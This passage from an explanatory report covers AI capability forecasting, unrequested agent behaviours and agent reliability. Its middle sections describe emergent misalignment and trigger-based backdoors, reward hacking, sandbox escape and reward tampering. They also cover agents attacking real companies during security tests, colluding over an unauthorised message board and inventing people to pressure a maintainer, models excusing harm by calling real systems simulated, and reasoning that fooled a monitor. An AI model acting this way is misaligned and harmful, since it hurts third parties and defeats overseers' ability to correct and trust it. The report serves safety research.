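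Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Each learned to copy repeated sequences abruptly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A forecast based only on the training settings, such as Aoyama and colleagues' formula, would give the same time for all 30. Howe set an alarm to go off when the score for a previous-token head passed a fixed level. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

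A rule based on training loss achieved the same correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change while it was happening. A forecast therefore needs two scores, one for how well it orders the runs and one for how early it comes.

Howe then set a fixed rule that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The forecast was correct for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs in a different artificial language. To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

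The alarm failed in a language that Howe constructed to defeat it, in which knowing the previous token helped with prediction even without any repetition. Previous-token heads formed because they were useful without induction, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying. Assuming a fixed delay between the alarm and the ability was also unreliable, because halving the size of each training update, or the amount of text per update, more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, and a range based on this ratio correctly predicted when copying would appear in all five runs with a new setting.

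This is one author's study of one ability in toy models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Published checkpoints of larger models show the same order of events. In OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the model could not yet copy. But most abilities that developers would want to be warned about have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also rarely have a second training run to check for false alarms, let alone a set of deliberately blocked runs.

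### Does loss measure capability?

Individual abilities of future models are hard to forecast, but loss might serve as an overall measure of ability. Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which is calculated from loss, in this way. He suggests that developers agree on limits they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On OpenAI's test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

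Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. He adds that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In his post, Pachocki concedes the related point that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, although it can greatly improve the answers.

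Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models.

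OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend in 2026, but the Epoch index and another measure of capability did not break from theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, so it would not capture this difference. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

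Loss is a good guide to ability when comparing models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that such models have the same abilities if their pretraining loss is the same, even when their size, design or tokenizer differs. This is compatible with Patel and colleagues' correlation of 0.36, because their 18 models came from six families and differed in later training. A developer can therefore use loss to compare its own base models, but a user can't use it to choose between two companies' agents.

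### Abilities that nobody is testing for

In every successful forecast of an ability described here, researchers already knew which ability they were looking for. PassUntil needs a program that can recognise a correct answer, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and Howe's alarm needs a mechanism that researchers have already found. Loss can be predicted without any of these, but it is a single average, so it can't show which skills will account for its next fall. Pachocki, for example, forecast that something important should happen at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but didn't say what, so almost any impressive result would appear to confirm the forecast.

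Once testers find an ability in one base model, they can expect it in others that reach the same loss on the same data. But someone must first find the ability, usually by trying a finished model on many different tasks.

Unwanted behaviour is harder to predict, because an agent can misbehave in more ways than anyone can list. Qu and colleagues could count how often coding agents deleted files they should have kept, but only after thinking of a test folder that contained an irreplaceable backup. A developer with the same idea could sample thousands of runs and estimate the rate for the next model. If the developer tested only how well agents tidy folders, they could see a perfect score and have no warning that the agents delete such backups.

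## What unrequested behaviours do agents show, and where do they come from?

Language models have picked up helpful habits that their developers never asked for, such as checking their own work. They have also picked up harmful ones. In 2026, for example, several models broke into computers unrelated to their tasks. Both kinds seem to arise in much the same way, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a high score, whether or not the developers intended it.

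### Checking and backtracking

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for formatting the reasoning and answer correctly. Nothing scored the reasoning itself, and the model had no worked solutions to imitate. During training, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly stopped to check a step, found a mistake and tried another approach. Words typical of such passages, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent.

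A reward for the answer alone can have this effect because the training method raises the probability of every token in attempts that score above the average for the same problem. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of attempts, and succeeds in 40% of attempts with a check and 20% of those without. Checked attempts then make up 18% of the successes. If each round of training raised the model's checking rate to the rate among its successful attempts, the checking rate would rise from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64% in four rounds. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but it also requires the behaviour to appear in some attempts at the start.

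Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek's base model and several others already wrote passages checking their own work before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in response length to a flaw in the reinforcement learning method. The method divided the penalty for a wrong answer among all its tokens, so each token in a longer answer was penalised less. Longer reasoning is therefore not in itself a sign of more careful reasoning.

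In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this starting point matters by giving two small base models the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen, which already sometimes checked its work and backtracked, improved far more than Llama, which rarely did. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of checking and backtracking, it caught up, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that with hundreds of attempts per problem, base models solved more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions.

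These experiments used small or early models, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can never create a new skill. In R1-Zero, reinforcement learning mostly made a rare behaviour common. That is still a large gain for users, who usually want one good attempt and can't pick it out of hundreds.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on one bad behaviour can change how it behaves in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to eight such questions were misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers and users would want. In some, it praised the enslavement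 of humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 5% in a smaller open model after the same training, and the version of the paper later published in Nature reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Models did not become misaligned after fine-tuning on secure code, so training on code alone was not the cause. Nor did they become misaligned when the insecure code answered users who had asked for it for a security class. The models probably generalised from the original examples' implication that the assistant would harm a user who trusted it. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so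 a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern in such models that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Training an affected model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored it. On this account, pretraining had already taught the model to imitate many kinds of people, and the insecure code made it more likely to imitate an unpleasant kind.

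*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so "emergent" here means surprising and does not refer to model size. The group later trained models to be harmful on only one topic, but this took extra effort because a general tendency to harm fitted the training examples with smaller changes to the parameters. That would explain why models learn the general tendency by default, but not why pretraining makes it easier to learn.

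### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a score stands in for what the developers want, and a model can sometimes raise the score without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as looking up the answer on a public website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a subtler case from February 2026, when a model in training began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the prompt mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks responsible.

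It is hard to tell whether a model is serving its grader or its user, because both usually favour the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) taught copies of OpenAI's o3 that their grader favoured one behaviour and their users or developers another, then observed which the copies chose. The copies came from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and later copies chose the behaviour the grader favoured more often. This is good evidence that the training strengthened the tendency, though it comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have counteracted this effect.

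*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. If developers divide 10,000 training attempts evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they divide the same attempts among 1,000 kinds, the trick gets ten chances, but a strategy that works everywhere still gets 10,000. Such general strategies include checking one's work and working out how the grader scores an answer. Variety may therefore promote both good and bad general habits, but so far this is a theoretical prediction.

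Anthropic tested how far cheating can spread by training a model on 80 of its own training tasks where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor any of Anthropic's public models that took the same security simulations misbehaved as much.

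The experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, but ordinary training contains some too. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks in April 2026 to review them, it flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking and broken instructions. The company doesn't regard cheating as the only cause of misalignment. The wording of the task also matters. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that cheating led to much less wider misbehaviour when the instructions said it was acceptable, much as the security-class framing had made insecure code harmless.

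### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real outside organisations during security tests. The tests were versions of capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the model must break into a simulated system and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. The testers had switched off or reduced the filters that normally block such work, to measure what the models could do.

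In a test, OpenAI gave each agent one program to attack from inside a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, and used the same server as a message board. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack.

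The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had already found the correct flag by cheating, but they had read about a published version of the test whose scorer also checked how the flag was found. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so days of attacks did not raise their scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and refused to join. One stopped for that reason but resumed after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

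OpenAI concluded that four patterns contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI suspects the message board grew out of other training, in which agents were supposed to work together.

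Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) draws on a search of 141,006 test runs. In each incident, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued in all four runs after writing that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it realised the application was real.

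Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to have mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that judgement and the company's claims about what Claude had believed, which rested only on what Claude had written. It identifies two faults in the models, which are biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they are doing) and recklessness (tending to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

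Much of the evidence comes from restarting the models partway through the original transcripts, sometimes with changes. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued its attack in most of the repeats, so its good behaviour may have been luck that a single run would not have revealed.

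The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were Mythos 5 runs, out of 43 with that model (about 21%). The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the agent's actions to its pursuit of the task.

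### The part played by faulty tests

Faulty tests help explain all of these incidents. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR describes many of the tasks given to the agents involved as impossible. Anthropic's prompts gave false information about the internet and set no limits on where to look for the flag. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules.

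In a fourth Anthropic case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model then tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the set-up prevented this, and it went on to break into a third party's system. The case shows how much a fault in the set-up can matter, and it would be unfair to blame the run on the model refusing to give up.

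The faults do not explain every case. AISI observed unsanctioned actions even in some runs whose instructions were correct and sufficient, and many agents in OpenAI's test continued after noting that they were outside their task. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic had already reported that a model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, though the company did not expect this to raise the risk of serious harm significantly. Milder cases also occurred outside security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

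Ordinary users also set faulty tasks, such as finding a file that no longer exists or making a booking that isn't available, but the models they use generally have more safeguards. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT harness and instructions can make attempts to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100 times rarer. Anthropic estimates that the classifier that blocks risky actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of its first three incidents. The rates in these tests are therefore a poor guide to how often agents attack anything in ordinary use, but the tests are better evidence of what a model may do when it runs out of permitted options and nothing blocks the others.

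### Persistence at obstacles and at boundaries

Developers want an agent to try another way when a download fails, but not when a login page keeps it out. One hypothesis is that both behaviours come from a single trait, persistence, which training strengthens because agents that keep trying get more rewards. The two situations can look alike to the model, since in each a tool returns an error and the task remains unfinished. AISI and OpenAI both name persistence among the causes of their incidents. Anthropic cites a case that occurred outside testing, in which a software maintainer rejected an agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind.

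Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 at first seems to support the hypothesis that persistence is one trait, in which case one would expect a trade-off between usability and alignment. The company trained two versions. One practised on some tasks with a legitimate barrier, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The other didn't practise on these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it although it did slightly worse on alignment tests.

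But Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave those tasks out, and no longer thinks that they did much to make the model lazy. In a later experiment, researchers gave a copy of the model from halfway through its training more varied tasks of this kind. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose. Developers may therefore be able to teach a model to respect barriers without making it give up at every obstacle, though the experiment did not measure how well the model overcame legitimate obstacles.

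Anthropic also ran eight models through a simulated security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and through simulated programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
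| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. If one trait were responsible for both, models that often crossed boundaries in one test should tend to do so in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the security runs. Eight models are too few to settle this, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, because another model was trying to provoke misbehaviour in the tests. Still, the figures suggest that how readily a model crosses a boundary depends a good deal on the kind of boundary. No study cited here has measured helpful and harmful persistence in the same models, so the single trait remains a hypothesis.

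Reward hacking has somewhat firmer support as a cause. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the Opus model that Anthropic had trained on tasks it could cheat on carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight models in the table never did.

### Models that suspect a test

In the simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action while writing that both the systems and the people were real. In 76% of its harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

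The models were right that the test scenarios weren't real, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a model concludes in 90% of test runs that the scenario isn't real, takes a harmful action in a third of those runs, and never does so otherwise. It misbehaves in 30% of tests, but that result is consistent with very different rates in real use. If its conclusion follows the evidence, it might draw the same conclusion in only 1% of similar real tasks, and would then misbehave in about 0.3% of them. But if it draws the conclusion whenever doing so would excuse a harmful action, the real rate could stay near 30%.

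Mythos 5's behaviour on the real internet suggests that its claim to be in a simulation was an excuse. When Anthropic showed the outputs from that incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

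Training may have encouraged the habit, because many training tasks take place on imitation websites, where a model is right to guess that nothing is real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, the model used that guess to justify reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's card. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and such acts became less common as training went on.

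A model can also look safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

Monitoring agents in real use avoids some of these problems, but a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

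## Does an agent do the same job equally well each time?

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even when the request is identical. Newer models succeed more often, but on some kinds of task their results still vary between runs nearly as much as those of older models. Other failures happen on every attempt, so trying again doesn't help.

### Two agents with the same average

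Researchers describe repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and one attempt doesn't affect another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the probability of success on each attempt is 0 or 1.

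Suppose two agents each solve 80% of ten tasks on average. The steady one always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. The erratic one has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | almost 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The steady agent is easier to delegate to because the user can avoid giving it the two tasks it fails, as with the inbox agent that failed only on messages in foreign languages. The user has to check every result from the erratic agent, but that agent is more useful when checking takes little effort. For example, if a program can test the agent's code, the user can run the agent eight times and keep a version that works.

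Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving the same tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) notes that on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, GPT-4o's score fell from 60% for one attempt to 25% for eight successes in a row. The eight-attempt score would have been below 2% if GPT-4o had solved every task with probability 0.6, and 60% if it had always solved the same tasks.

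### Twelve metrics of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues break their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Runs take their actions in a similar order |
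| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool settings change |
| | Rewording | Accuracy holds up when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
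| | Brier score | Stated confidence is close to the actual result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| | Harm | The violations that occur are mild |

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and only an exact answer counts as correct. In the airline tasks, a simulated customer makes a request, such as changing or cancelling a booking, and a program then compares the airline's database with the correct result. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and again with faults, changed formats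 and reworded requests.

### A corrected formula and three leaks

The final version of the paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, differs from the February preprint in how it measures outcome consistency. The new formula for each task is

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if one run differs, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.36.

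The preprint's formula was supposed to give a similarly smooth scale. It divided the variance between runs by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at success rate p̂, and subtracted the result from 1. But it calculated the variance with a standard small-sample correction, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the software raised to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded twice. The final version drops the correction and divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate, so the score simplifies to (2p̂ − 1)².

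Four readers had independently noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's current results. The correction matters when comparing figures. In Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, outcome consistency ranges from 30% to 75%. On the tracker, which also includes newer models, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks.

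The team also closed three leaks in its GAIA tests. Agents could open a folder containing a file with the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites hosting the benchmark. It also fixed faults that had made agents fail, such as a missing component needed for every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The earlier accuracy figures could therefore have been too high or too low.

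### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

The main finding still held after these changes. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, averaged 16.7% accuracy across the two benchmarks and scored 0.69 for overall reliability. The most accurate agent on the tracker reached 80.0% and 0.85. The error rate fell by about three quarters, while the shortfall from perfect reliability fell by about half.

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and slightly on GAIA. New models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate, but Princeton found these two no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give scores that show where GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.2.

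| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

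On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was about the same. Its overall reliability was higher, mostly because it coped better with tool faults and rewording. The Princeton team's less favourable verdict is presumably based on a comparison with another version of GPT-5.2 it tested, which reasons at greater length. On τ-bench, both accuracy and reliability improved.

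Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is picked, may also have contributed. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting, so those models ran with their usual randomness. Even at zero, rounding errors and changes in server load can alter a result.

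Other evidence on size and consistency is mixed, and greater capability doesn't always make an agent more erratic. In Mehta's experiments, the most accurate model was also the most consistent. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) also cites work in which consistency on repeated tasks tended to rise with accuracy.

### Confidence before and after the average

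After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely these ratings match the success rate. An agent that says 70% on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is calculated by pairing successes with failures and finding the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Uninformative ratings score 0.5.

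Calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it succeeds) improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination (how well its confidence separates the tasks it completed from those it failed) generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Unusually, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, so its confidence ratings would lead a user to check its work more than necessary.

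### Tool faults and reworded requests

Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed, but the test was fairly mild. The test software interrupted 20% of tool calls with simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors. In the published pseudocode, it then retries each interrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases, so the agent has to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls. About one in five runs of a ten-call task would include such an error. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a long outage.

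Agents had more trouble when GPT-4o reworded each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 on this test, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. Scores varied widely, and recent models generally did somewhat better.

The effect of rewording a request depends on how much freedom the task allows. An airline agent has only a few valid ways to change a booking, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, which affects every later step. Some rewordings may also have lost a detail of the question, in which case the agent was not entirely at fault.

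### Similar tools, different details

Two runs can differ in their actions even if both succeed. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models, all now old, 19 tasks involving email, calendars, calculations and similar tools. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

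Yagubyan used edit distance to compare the order in which runs called their tools, counting tool calls instead of tokens. A run that searches, reads and sends differs from one that only searches and sends by one call out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. Average similarity was 0.87. The details the agents gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, at 0.69. The final replies almost never matched word for word.

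When the similarity of tool sequences was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. This gap is partly due to the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if it used every tool the task required. Skipping a required tool in some runs therefore lowered both an agent's consistency and its success rate.

Variation in the details had no clear link with success. Much of it was harmless, such as writing "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capitals. It may matter more in other tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests, and a refund can be wrong even when the agent calls the right tool.

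Vague requests made agents less consistent. For requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", consistency in the details was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. There were only four vague tasks, but the result suggests that users can reduce variation by saying more precisely what they want.

### Disagreement as a warning

Variation between runs can help a user find errors. Mehta ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several texts. The agents could search for a text, read it and give an answer. On average, ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

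Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, but only 41–65% where they used four or more. Hard questions explain much of this gap, because they cause both errors and varied searches. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between varied searches and errors remained for Gemini 3 Pro and, more weakly, for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user who doesn't know how hard a question is can still treat disagreement as a warning.

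Disagreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.62 to 0.78, on the same scale as discrimination. On a smaller set of 100 questions, Mehta found that disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 and the models' own confidence ratings scored only 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to chance. Combining the two did not help.

It might seem natural to run an agent three times and take the majority answer. This gained very little:

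| Model | One run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

If each run of an agent had an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of three runs would be right about 90% of the time. Taking the majority answer raised GPT-5's accuracy by only half a percentage point, so most of its errors must have recurred across runs. For three of the models, accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed and leaving the other questions to a person was more useful than majority voting.

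This method costs three times as much, which Mehta puts at $0.03 to $0.15 per question. It is also hard to use when actions have consequences. Mehta's agents only searched and read, but a user can't let an agent send the same email three times to see whether the runs agree. The runs would have to use a copy of the mailbox or stop before the agent sent the email.

### Making the same mistake again

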